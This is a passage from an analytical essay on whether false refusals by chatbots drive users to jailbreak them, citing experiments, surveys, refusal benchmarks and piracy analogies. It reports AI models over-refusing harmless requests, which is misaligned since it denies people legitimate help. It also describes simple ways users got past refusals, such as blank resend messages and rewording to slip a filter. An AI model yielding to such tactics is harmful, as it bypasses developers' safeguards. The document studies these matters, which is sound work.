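The most detailed experiment on how people react to refusals is *Let Them Down Easy!*, which had 480 people in the United States rate eight exchanges each. Every question was neutral on its face, and the researchers gave each participant a motive for asking it. When the question was a request for classic jokes, they told some participants to imagine they were humorists compiling a coffee-table book, and others to imagine they wanted jokes to offend people with.

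The participants then saw one of five kinds of reply, which GPT-4o had written in advance, and rated it on several scales from 1 to 7. Adding the effects that the paper reports to its baseline gives these averages:

| Reply | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.28 |
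| Refusal with an offer of related help | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.24 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.61 | 4.51 | 3.30 |
| Flat refusal | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.51 |

Responses that gave less of an answer generally caused more frustration, as the need explanation predicts. Giving a reason improved the ethical rating by 0.91 points over a flat refusal but reduced frustration by only 0.54. Participants seem to have partly accepted the reason while remaining annoyed that they had no answer.

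But the success of partial compliance also fits reactance. In this experiment, the partial replies were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was left out. Participants who got them received some information and weren't told "no", and the ratings can't separate the effects of the two. A chatbot that openly said it was leaving out the risky detail might annoy people more.

How well the reply matched participants' expectations accounted for about 39% of the variation in frustration, while the motive they were acting out accounted for almost none. The 39% figure probably exaggerates the role of expectations, because participants rated the match and their frustration at the same time. Someone disappointed with a reply would tend to report both a worse match and more frustration.

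The paper also says that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. For frustration, its own results point the other way. The analysis has separate terms for the motive, the kind of reply, and whether the reply suited the motive. But each participant had either all the harmless requests refused or all the malicious ones, so the motive and the reply together determine whether the two match. The separate terms therefore mean little on their own, and only their sum is informative. Compared with a person who had a harmless motive and got a full answer, the extra frustration after a flat refusal was:

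harmless motive: 2.58 + 0.69 = 3.27 points

malicious motive: 2.58 − 0.34 + 0.54 = 2.78 points

Flat refusals frustrated people a great deal whether their request was harmless or malicious, but people with harmless requests were about half a point more frustrated. After partial compliance, the gap was only 0.04 points.

The participants were role-playing throughout. They didn't need the jokes and couldn't send another message after the refusal. The closest measure of behaviour was how likely they said they were to keep using the chatbot. A low score suggests that a frustrated user would leave rather than try to jailbreak it.

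### Reasons and reproaches

If refusals lead to jailbreaking because the rules seem arbitrary, giving reasons should help. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 2026) tested whether reasons still help when refusals become frequent. Each of the 599 participants read answers to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, with or without a short reason such as conflicting information. Among people who saw two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among people who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

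A reason may therefore become less persuasive when repeated, although two extra refusals are a small basis for a general rule. People were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. That fits the need explanation, or at least a preference for getting some kind of answer.

Participants who saw the refusals rated the other answers just as accurate as people who saw no refusals did. This is mild evidence against the idea that one bad refusal discredits everything else. But Nahar and colleagues studied refusals for lack of knowledge, and "I am unable to answer" doesn't contain the accusation that a safety refusal often does.

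For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used another model to classify the replies. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could cause, while 23% gave no reason and only 6% cited the developer's policy. An ethical reason puts the blame on the request and, by implication, on the person who made it, whereas citing policy makes the company responsible for the refusal.

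The OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Across all the models, 39% of refusals included some useful alternative. The loss of apologies should make newer refusals provoke more jailbreaking if reactance is mainly about tone, but the alternatives should reduce it if people mainly need an answer.

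The requests in this study were harmful, so a moral objection was often fair. The same objection would be insulting to the tenant or the novelist. Some replies also suggested that the user might need mental health support, and Li and colleagues think this could provoke people into contesting the refusal. They did not test how anyone reacted, and they list users' "attempts to negotiate the boundary" among the topics for future studies.

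*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025), a theoretical essay on chatbots that break off emotional conversations, quotes users from earlier research who called refusals "arbitrary" and described having to "fight with AI to get empathy". The second phrase suggests that some of them pushed back. The people Tang and colleagues interviewed about similar refusals mostly gave up or went elsewhere. Neither source shows which response is more common.

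### From annoyance to action

Frustration with refusals is common among keen users, though made-up facts are their main complaint. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) asked chatbot users to name the systems' most frustrating limitation. Of 170 written answers, 38 concerned made-up facts and 26 (15%) concerned censorship, the second most common complaint, which included over-refusal and blocks on creative writing. The researchers treat the counts as rough because they recruited mainly through technology forums and sorted the answers without an independent check.

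Many of these people could easily switch chatbots, since more than four in five people in the same survey used at least two. The 26 people who rated Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it. Switching would probably satisfy people who only need an answer, but not someone like Pliny, who wants to beat the restriction itself.

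Annoyance and attempts to get round a filter appeared together in one small experiment, reported in *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers from Google DeepMind talked to a chatbot about identity for up to ten minutes. A filter scored each chatbot reply for offensiveness and replaced those above a threshold with "I don't know". Several people found this frustrating, and one felt "stonewalled". Another wanted to work out which questions about identity would get past the filter, and a third took the stock reply as a cue to start over.

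These volunteers had asked ordinary questions on a subject the researchers had given them. When the filter blocked their questions, at least one of them started studying it to find questions it would allow. That is close to the path from a false refusal to everyday jailbreaking, though it is a mild form of jailbreaking. The volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI, so they may have been more curious about filters than most people.

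The experiment also tested whether giving people control helps. Each volunteer had a second conversation in which, if a reply scored in a middle range, the chatbot named the offending words and asked whether the person wanted to see it. They always said yes. They rated this version 66.8 out of 100 for ease of use, compared with 58.9 for the ordinary filter. Chien and colleagues interpret this as a preference for control, which would fit reactance. But the filter also intervened half as often, 2.4 times per conversation against 4.8, so people may simply have liked getting more answers. They also felt less able to change the chatbot's replies than with the ordinary filter, perhaps because the offer had raised their hopes.

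Kireyev's analysis of chat logs comes closest to measuring jailbreaking. It found jailbreak-style tactics more often after refusals than after answers. In one large group of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages that users sent after a refusal were blank. A blank message makes the model try again, and often produced what it had just refused to write. Sending one takes no ingenuity and gives no outlet for anger, so these users seem to have been motivated more by wanting the answer than by resenting the rule.

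The wording of refusals may also affect what users do. With one version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced the share of users who wrote again by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6. If short refusals annoy people more, the annoyance seems to have made them leave rather than try to get around the refusal. But long refusals may contain more useful information, and Kireyev did not test whether the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

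### An experiment that would measure jailbreaking

None of the studies of annoyance measured jailbreaking as an outcome. Chien and colleagues learned about the workarounds only because some volunteers mentioned them in written comments. Kireyev counted jailbreak-style messages but did not measure how users felt or establish whether refusals caused those messages.

Random assignment would solve that problem. Researchers could recruit regular chatbot users and pay a bonus for a task that requires one harmless piece of information, such as writing a convincing burglary scene. At the crucial question, the chatbot would give each person partial compliance, a flat refusal or a refusal with a moral reproach, chosen at random. Participants could then do as they liked for 20 minutes. People who did not know which reply each participant had received would read the conversations and count attempts to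 get what the chatbot had withheld. The main result would be:

effect of a flat refusal = (share who try after a flat refusal) − (share who try after partial compliance)

If the true shares were 30% and 20%, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A few additions would separate the three explanations. Half of the people who were refused could immediately receive the missing information on a separate page. If they had only needed the answer, nearly all should stop trying to get around the refusal, but if reactance was driving them, many should continue. The flat refusal and the reproach would withhold the same information, so any difference between those two groups would come from the wording.

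A later, unrelated task would test whether a false refusal reduces the authority of other refusals. All participants would see the chatbot refuse a request that it clearly should refuse, such as one for a stranger's home address (which would be fictional). If participants who had met a false refusal earlier tried harder to get the address than those who had not, the false refusal would have had that effect.

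The researchers should ask only half the participants how annoyed they were, because the question itself might encourage people to resist the refusal. They should also follow everyone for about a week, with permission, since an annoyed user might try another chatbot or look up a jailbreak prompt at home.

Companies have enough traffic to run an experiment like this on live users, but Kireyev points out an ethical problem. Testing a refusal policy normally means deliberately answering some of the risky requests it would refuse. The experiment described here avoids this by refusing harmless requests instead. It would irritate some participants, and the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, but nobody would receive dangerous information.

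## Would fewer false refusals remove the reason to jailbreak?

If a developer stopped its chatbot from giving false refusals and changed nothing else, the tenant would learn how to open her door the first time she asked. She would have no reason to reword her question or look for a jailbreak prompt, and neither would anyone else who only wanted a harmless answer. People who jailbreak for other reasons would notice little difference, so the overall effect depends on how many people are in each group.

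### The case that they would

The direct effect is that an answered request needs no workaround. There could also be an indirect effect on people who have not yet learned where to find jailbreak prompts. Suppose that finding a prompt that works takes 30 minutes, using it afterwards takes one minute, and each refused answer is worth ten minutes of a user's time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the frequency of refusals matters. For someone who expects *n* refusals, the search is worth the trouble only if:

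10*n* > 30 + *n*, which means *n* > 3.3

A person who expects four refusals will look for a jailbreak, but won't bother if they expect only two. If half of the four refusals are false and the developer removes them, that person no longer has a reason to look. The argument doesn't apply to rewording a question, which takes seconds and requires no search.

The refusals that remain might also look more reasonable. If mistaken refusals make people lose respect for a chatbot's rules, fewer mistakes should make people more willing to accept the other refusals, though the evidence for this is thin.

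### Who would carry on

People who enjoy getting past refusals would still have the warranted ones to attack. Inie and colleagues place them in a long line of people who challenge the limits of computers. Robert Tappan Morris, who wrote a program that brought down much of the early internet in 1988, did it "simply to see if it could be done". Many people who broke the copy protection on games did so as a hobby, with no interest in making money. The same paper describes HackAPrompt, a global competition in which the aim was almost always to make a model write "I have been PWNED", a sentence none of the competitors can have needed.

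Disputed refusals would remain too, so the many people who jailbreak chatbots to get erotic fiction would have the same reason to continue.

Some people might keep jailbreaking out of habit. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak prompt at the start of every conversation never finds out whether the chatbot would have answered without it. Shen and colleagues found that the best-known prompts barely increased how often ChatGPT gave legal or medical advice in early 2023, so some people were probably using them for questions it would have answered anyway. If a developer removed every false refusal, these users might not notice for months.

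### An illustration from the British survey

Grosse and Ebert's survey allows only a rough, illustrative estimate of how many jailbreakers would be affected by fewer false refusals, because they did not ask whether the refusals were mistaken.

Of the 231 people who had tried to get past a refusal, 120 (52%) said they wanted information. About 126 people had a single reason, and if they split evenly among the three on offer, 42 (18% of all jailbreakers) wanted information and nothing else. Those 42 would presumably not have tried if the chatbot had answered. The other 78 also mentioned fun or boundaries, and might have tried anyway. The number of people who jailbroke only because they lacked an answer therefore lies somewhere between 42 and 120, and the share that better refusals would have spared the attempt is:

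share spared = (share of their refusals that were false) × (42 to 120) ÷ 231

If half of the refusals were false, the figure would be 21 to 60 people, or 9% to 26% of jailbreakers. The table shows how this range changes with the assumed share of false refusals.

| Share of refusals that were false | Jailbreakers spared, low estimate | Jailbreakers spared, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% |
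| 25% | 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 9% | 26% |
| 75% | 14% | 39% |
| 90% | 16% | 47% |

Nobody has measured the figure in the first column. At 10%, false refusals would hardly matter to everyday jailbreaking, while at 90% they could account for nearly half of the people who do it.

The even split is also a guess. The survey's totals are consistent with anywhere from 17 to 82 people having wanted only information, so the low estimate in the 50% row could be anywhere from 4% to 18%. Even the high estimates could be too low, because someone who wanted a harmless story may have ticked "fun or entertainment" and been counted as a player.

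Repeated attempts, by contrast, lower the estimate. The formula works best for people who met one refusal and tried once to get past it, but 117 of the 231 had tried more than once. Someone with two refused requests would avoid jailbreaking altogether only if both refusals were false. If half of all refusals are false and a person's two refusals are unrelated, there is a one in four chance that both are false. Assuming the 117 each tried exactly twice, and people who wanted information were as likely as anyone else to try again, the range falls from 9–26% to about 7–19%. It would fall less if the same people kept meeting false refusals, which seems likely, since people tend to ask about the same subjects.

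The number of jailbreakers is also a poor measure of the number of attempts. If the 117 repeaters made ten attempts each, they and the 114 people who tried once would account for 1,284 attempts. Preventing the 114 single attempts would roughly halve the number of jailbreakers but cut attempts by only 9%. Counting people can also understate the reduction. If a crime writer attempts a jailbreak after each of eight refusals in a year, and seven of those refusals are false, removing the false ones would cut the writer's attempts from eight to one, but the writer would still count as a jailbreaker.

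### What happened when Apple added the missing features

Apple's first iPhone, released in 2007, had no copy and paste, no video recording and no way to install other companies' apps. According to The Next Web's *Jailbreaking helped shape the iPhone's past, but what about its future*, jailbreaking was the first way to get all of these. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and had added the other features by 2011. If people jailbroke their phones to get what Apple didn't offer, jailbreaking should have declined over those years.

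The early figures don't show a decline. Jay Freeman ran Cydia, the main source of software for jailbroken iPhones. The Next Web's *Cydia and Jailbreak apps* (2011) reports that Cydia had 4 million users in August 2009, about 10% of people with an iPhone or iPod Touch. Freeman also asked Flurry, an analytics company, to estimate the share of Apple devices with Cydia, and its estimates ranged from 6% to 12%. He explained that the share dropped to 6% whenever Apple released a new version of its software, because people updated to get the new features, and then crept back up to 12%. People were evidently willing to lose their jailbreaks for Apple's new features, but enough of them jailbroke their phones again to bring the share back up.

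In March 2013, Cydia had 23 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Popular jailbreak software Cydia hits 14m monthly users on iOS 6* (2013). Evasi0n, a new jailbreaking tool, had come out a month earlier, and people had downloaded it 7 million times in four days. Apple was selling almost 48 million iPhones a quarter by then, so the share of owners who jailbroke may have been falling even as the number of jailbreakers rose.

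The steep fall in jailbreaking came later. SANS's *Twelve Word Tuesday* (2017) cites data from the security company Skycure showing that 0.56% of Apple's mobile devices were jailbroken in 2016. Another security company, Zimperium, put the figure at 1 in 2,500 (0.04%) in *Catch Me If You Can* (2025). Zimperium counted its own customers' devices, many of which are probably work phones, whose owners have more reason not to jailbreak them. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with Freeman's, but that difference can't easily explain a fall from around 10% to well under 1%.

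Zimperium attributes the decline of iPhone jailbreaking to both extra customisation and tighter security. Freeman stressed customisation in Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*. He said jailbreaking once gave people "killer features" and now gave them "a small minor modification". He described a "death spiral" in which fewer jailbreakers attracted fewer developers, who made fewer things worth jailbreaking for. If jailbreak prompts work the same way, losing the people who only want an answer could leave fewer users to test prompts and report which ones have failed. But many prompt writers do it for fun, so they may depend less on an audience than Cydia's developers did on customers.

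The timing fits tighter security at least as well. By 2016, according to Apple's head of security, a jailbreak required five to ten separate flaws in the phone's software. A hacker who found enough of them could sell the result for up to $1 million, which left little reason to give it away. Vice reports that users had stopped demanding jailbreaks, but also that people were bombarding Luca Todesco, a 19-year-old who could still jailbreak the newest iPhone, with requests to release his method. iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*, written from a hobbyist's point of view, dates the steepest loss of interest to the release of iOS 18, when iOS 17 still had no jailbreak. The history suggests that new features made jailbreaking less attractive, but that it became rare only once it was also very hard.

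A chatbot developer can't count on making jailbreaking as hard for ordinary users as Apple did. An iPhone owner depends on an expert to find flaws, which Apple can then repair, whereas a chatbot user can just reword the request. A developer also has good reason never to grant some requests, while Apple could give most of its customers what they wanted without endangering anyone. Even so, no feature Apple added to the iPhone would have satisfied people who jailbroke it to get paid software for free. Aaron Ash, who sold a $2.99 add-on called Barrel through Cydia, said that only one in every hundred downloads was paid for.

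### What happened when television became legal to watch online

Studies of video piracy give a more precise measure of the effect of meeting demand, because companies sometimes add or withdraw programmes for reasons unrelated to piracy. In December 2007, the American network NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store after a dispute over prices. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) compared illegal downloads of NBC's programmes in the two weeks before and after with those of ABC, CBS and Fox, which had stayed on iTunes. The withdrawal raised piracy of NBC's programmes by 11.4%, or about 48,000 downloads a day, but sales of NBC's DVD box sets on Amazon didn't change. People who could no longer buy an episode online seem to have looked for another way to download it.

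NBC had been selling about 23,000 episodes a day on iTunes, so piracy rose by roughly twice the sales NBC lost. The likely range was 13,500 to 77,400 extra downloads a day, however, so the rise may have been smaller than the lost sales. Danaher and colleagues think piracy has a high initial barrier, which could be the effort of learning to use file-sharing software, the moral discomfort of doing something illegal, or both. Once people have overcome it, they can keep downloading with almost no difficulty, and they take more than they used to buy. Similarly, a person who learned to jailbreak because of a false refusal could go on to do it for many other reasons.

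When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programmes fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks. The smaller change is weak evidence that people keep a habit they have learned. Given the study's margin of error, the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 12%. The return also coincided with the new television season, which made piracy much more erratic. The data can't rule out that all the new pirates went back to buying.

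A 2009 case is a closer parallel to removing false refusals because it involved adding something people wanted. ABC put recent episodes of nine series on Hulu, a free streaming site with ads. In *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon, Smith and Telang found that piracy of those episodes fell by nearly 20% relative to series whose availability had not changed. With only nine series, a difference that large could have arisen by chance about 13% of the time in their main comparison, although the evidence was somewhat stronger over shorter periods. They found almost no difference on the same dates a year earlier, before ABC joined Hulu.

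Small inconveniences can also matter. In *Pirate and chill*, Frick, Fletcher and Smith (2023) studied films that moved from Netflix to Hulu because of a contract dispute. The films were still legal to stream, but Google searches suggesting that people wanted to watch them illegally rose by 20% relative to searches for films that stayed on Netflix. These searches don't prove that anyone watched a pirated copy.

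All these studies measured total piracy, so they can't show whether established pirates changed their behaviour. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* describes an experiment on established pirates. A telecommunications company randomly chose households that had used BitTorrent, the file-sharing system most associated with video piracy, and gave them a free package of films and television programmes for 45 days. On average, these households downloaded 4.2% less from the internet but were just as likely to use BitTorrent as before. Those whose tastes matched the package were 18% less likely to use BitTorrent.

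The free package didn't offer what the average household in that experiment was looking for, just as a chatbot that gets better at answering questions about locks doesn't help a jailbreaker who wants erotica. Even among households whose tastes matched the package well, most of the piracy continued, perhaps because the package still lacked many of the films they wanted, or because they were used to BitTorrent. If jailbreaking is similar, reducing false refusals would do more to keep new users from learning to jailbreak than to change the habits of people who already do.

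The comparison with piracy is loose. Piracy saves money, so people have a reason to continue even when a legal copy is available, whereas a user who can get a direct answer saves nothing by jailbreaking. A pirated episode is also as good as a bought one, while a jailbreak prompt can make the answer worse, as when the one from FlowGPT made ChatGPT refuse to write campaign emails. So people who want only information should find it easier to give up jailbreaking than pirates do to give up piracy. However, people have to learn to use BitTorrent, while almost anyone can rephrase a question, and keeping people from finding jailbreak prompts would not prevent this simpler kind of jailbreaking.

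### Would less jailbreaking mean less harm?

The number of jailbreakers is a poor measure of harm. No one would need to jailbreak a chatbot that answered every request, but it would help burglars and would-be poisoners. If a developer reduced false refusals by making the model more lenient in general, jailbreaking could fall while harm rose.

Removing only the false refusals avoids this problem but leaves malicious users with the same reason to jailbreak, because they want answers that the chatbot is right to withhold. Serious misuse can also outlast hobbyist jailbreaking, as it did on the iPhone. Public jailbreaks had become scarce by 2016, but that year researchers caught a jailbreak that government hackers had made to spy on people. Hobbyists' work can help attackers, too. Two former Apple employees told Vice that hackers had taken a public jailbreak, changed its last step and used it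 against iPhone owners. Criminals might therefore have less to reuse if there were fewer hobbyists, but the people who write jailbreak prompts are often those who would be least affected by a drop in false refusals.

Fewer false refusals could make malicious attempts easier to spot. Grosse and Ebert note that developers may struggle to tell playful behaviour from a real attack, and frustrated users, such as a novelist rephrasing a question about poison, make this harder. How much it would help depends on how rare malicious attempts are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 attempts are malicious, and fewer false refusals remove between 9% and 26% of the rest, a range borrowed from the survey estimate. The malicious share would rise from 1% to between 1.1% and 1.35%. Someone reviewing attempts at random would still have to read at least 74 on average to find each malicious one, compared with 100 before.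 Malicious attempts would make up half of the total only if 980 of the 990 harmless ones disappeared.

Removing false refusals could help automated detection more than the percentages suggest, if false refusals produce most of the ambiguous cases. Frustrated people with ordinary questions are probably the hardest to distinguish from criminals with a cover story, since both give innocent reasons for wanting a particular piece of information. Someone who makes a chatbot swear is easier to dismiss. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing false refusals improves detection.

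Grosse and Ebert warn that employees who explore a company's chatbot out of curiosity, without malice, could expose customer or payroll data if the chatbot has access to it. Answering more of their harmless questions might not stop these employees, because they are testing limits. The researchers recommend either technical safeguards that keep such data from anyone who doesn't need it or not using chatbots for that work.

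## What happened to jailbreaking when developers loosened or tightened their rules?

If unreasonable refusals cause much of everyday jailbreaking, people should jailbreak less after a developer relaxes its rules and more after it tightens them. Between 2023 and 2026, developers' models became much less likely to refuse harmless requests on most sensitive subjects. Then, in June 2026, Anthropic released a model with filters that blocked many harmless questions about biology and computer security. No developer seems to have published how many people tried to jailbreak its chatbot before and after such a change, so we have to infer the effect from weaker evidence.

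### Are false refusals rarer than they were?

Newer models refuse fewer harmless prompts on the early tests. *XSTest* contains 250 such prompts, and in 2023 Meta's Llama 2, running with its standard safety instructions, refused 38% of them outright. In August 2026, Jordan ran the same test on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), and none refused more than 2.8%. Jordan also used two harder collections of harmless prompts, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, and counted a reply as a refusal only if two models from other companies both judged it to be one.

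| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by a filter | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The higher figures come from tests designed around harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, so they don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses a quarter of ordinary questions. OR-Bench-Hard consists of prompts that leading models of 2024 often refused. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, refused about nine in ten of them, whereas Opus 5 and its filter together stopped 23.6%. That is a big improvement, but a test built from older models' mistakes tends to make newer models look better by comparison.

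Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Many earlier researchers searched for stock refusal phrases. Over all 7,664 of Jordan's prompts, some of which were harmful, that method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. The same method underestimated Opus 5's rate (7.0% against the judges' 11.5%).

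Developers' own tests give much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September with Claude Fable 5.1, reports tests using harmless requests on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them, less than a hundredth of its rate on FalseReject. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions, its rate rose to 0.47%. Fable 5.1's rate rose from zero to 0.34%, while the share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 94.7% to 99.5%. So the instructions prevented far more harmful answers than they caused false refusals, at least on Anthropic's prompts.

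Biology is the main exception. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts, asked five times each, so a different set might have given quite different results. Wording probably doesn't explain the high rate for Opus 4.7, which refused at least 83% of the benign prompts under every framing the researchers tried. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused almost none of the benchmark's prompts, benign or not, under the standard framing. How often a biologist is refused could therefore depend heavily on which chatbot they use.

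Asking again seldom helps with the newest models. Jordan repeated each refused prompt four more times, leaving out the clearly harmful ones, and got a mixture of refusals and answers for between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model. Counting doubtful replies more generously raised the share to between 22% and 34%. In the chat logs from 2023, by contrast, sending GPT-3.5 a blank message after a refusal often produced the answer. A user who gets a false refusal now is less likely to get past it by trying again, and has more reason to reword the question or go elsewhere.

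### What safe completions changed

OpenAI's largest change to refusals came with GPT-5 in August 2025. Instead of training the model to decide whether a request was acceptable, the company began scoring the reply. Yuan and colleagues give each reply a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and train the model to maximise their product:

reward = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores show how this works for the question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. A full answer, with currents and wire lengths, might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, and the reward is the product of the two, 0. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A reply that withholds the figures but names the relevant safety standards and offers to draft questions for the supplier might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model learns to prefer this last reply, which is partial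 compliance. If someone states an intention to hurt people, the model should still refuse even general information that it would give to others.

To test the method, OpenAI took about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic and compared GPT-5 with o3, which it had trained to refuse. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe replies were more helpful. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

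GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that were identical except for this method. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. So the method most improved replies to people whom the model was right to refuse. However, the automated grader tended to label ambiguous prompts malicious, so some of the gain probably went to people like the novelist. The tenant, whose question is plainly harmless once understood, would have gained less.

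Some users may be worse off. A licensed fireworks technician who asked the pyrotechnics question neutrally got the full calculation from o3. GPT-5 withholds it, which gives him a new refusal to get around, although it does direct him to the manufacturer's data sheet.

Partial replies frustrated people much less than flat refusals in the role-playing experiment described earlier, so safe completions ought to have reduced the wish to jailbreak. However, Yuan and colleagues compared the replies without measuring what users did after reading them. The prompts came from real conversations, so OpenAI presumably has the records to check whether fewer people rephrased their requests.

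OpenAI's written rules moved in the same direction. The company revised its Model Spec in February 2025 to put more weight on intellectual freedom, and reorganised it in October 2026. Neither revision makes a good before-and-after test, because publishing new rules doesn't by itself change the chatbot people are using that day.

### A forum that grew seventeenfold

The best-known jailbreaking forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, grew fast while false refusals were becoming rarer on most subjects. It had about 13,500 members in late 2023 and, according to PiunikaWeb, more than 229,000 users when Reddit banned it in December 2025. This growth looks like evidence that reducing false refusals did nothing to reduce demand for jailbreaks.

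Most of the growth could simply reflect the growth of ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Relative to ChatGPT's audience, then, the forum roughly doubled:

late 2023: 13,500 ÷ 100 million = 13.5 members per 100,000 weekly users

late 2025: 229,000 ÷ 800 million = 28.6 members per 100,000 weekly users

Even the doubling of the forum's membership doesn't show that interest rose, because membership is cumulative. Someone who joined in 2023 to get one question answered is counted until they leave, while people who stop using ChatGPT drop out of its weekly user count right away. The forum gained about 215,500 members in two years, or 9,000 a month. If they joined at a steady pace, that was nine new members a month for every 100,000 weekly users at the beginning and 1.1 at the end. The totals could therefore reflect either a doubling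 of interest or a fall of nearly nine-tenths in the rate at which ChatGPT users joined.

The totals may not measure the same thing, either. PiunikaWeb writes of "users", which could mean members or recent visitors. People may also have moved to the forum from sites that had closed or stopped updating, such as Jailbreak Chat. Monthly counts of people posting or asking for a working prompt would be a better guide, especially if they separated people asking for erotica from people asking about their lease.

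### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI came close to running the clearest test of whether looser rules reduce jailbreaking. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". Sexual requests dominate the public records of jailbreaking, and most of the refusals involved are disputed. If adults could get erotic stories by asking, a large group of jailbreakers would no longer have a reason to jailbreak.

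OpenAI planned to release the feature in December, put it off until early 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot, and some investors saw little profit in it. The company also planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking identity documents, and in internal tests the estimate was wrong for about one person in ten.

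Had OpenAI gone ahead, it could have compared sexual jailbreak attempts with all the others:

effect = (percentage change in sexual attempts) − (percentage change in other attempts)

Subtracting the change in other attempts would remove the effect of anything that altered jailbreaking in general, such as a new safeguard or a burst of publicity. Adults whom the age-estimation system mistook for minors would also have given OpenAI a ready-made comparison group, since they would have kept getting refusals while other adults did not. The group would have been imperfect because adults who write like teenagers may also resemble them in how they jailbreak.

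The result could still have been misleading. People who had left for services with looser rules might have come back and tried to get around the remaining limits, raising the total number of attempts even if each person made fewer. And a fall in attempts to get erotica would be little evidence of how people who want legal advice or a recipe for a bomb would behave.

If reactance matters, the cancellation itself may have led to more jailbreak attempts, because for five months OpenAI had led adults to expect this freedom. Nobody seems to have measured whether sexual jailbreak attempts rose in March 2026.

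### Grok's looser rules

xAI introduced Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions most other systems rejected. If people jailbreak mainly because the rules are too strict, Grok's users should have had less need to.

Some Grok users still shared jailbreaks, including in the Telegram group whose members mostly wanted to harass and abuse women. The group fits the prediction that when rules are loosened, the people who keep jailbreaking are those whose requests were never acceptable. But it is weak evidence, because journalists investigating abuse will find groups like this one, while users who bypass a Grok filter to finish a harmless story are unlikely to make the news. The group also wanted images, and an image generator can have stricter safeguards than the chatbot it belongs to.

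Following the same users through a change in Grok's rules would be a better test of how rules affect jailbreaking than comparing the number of jailbreakers on Grok and ChatGPT, which wouldn't settle the question even if someone had counted them. People choose their chatbots, and the survey by Awan and colleagues found that some pick Grok for its content policy. Some of them might otherwise have been jailbreaking ChatGPT, so Grok's looser rules could have reduced jailbreaking there without affecting the number of jailbreakers on Grok. Grok may equally have attracted people who enjoy testing the limits of any chatbot they use.

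### When a jailbreak makes the filter stricter

Developers also tighten their safeguards in response to jailbreaks, which can lead to more refusals for ordinary users. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. When the company introduced them in early 2025, it reported that they raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A later version, described in January 2026, flagged only 0.05% of traffic.

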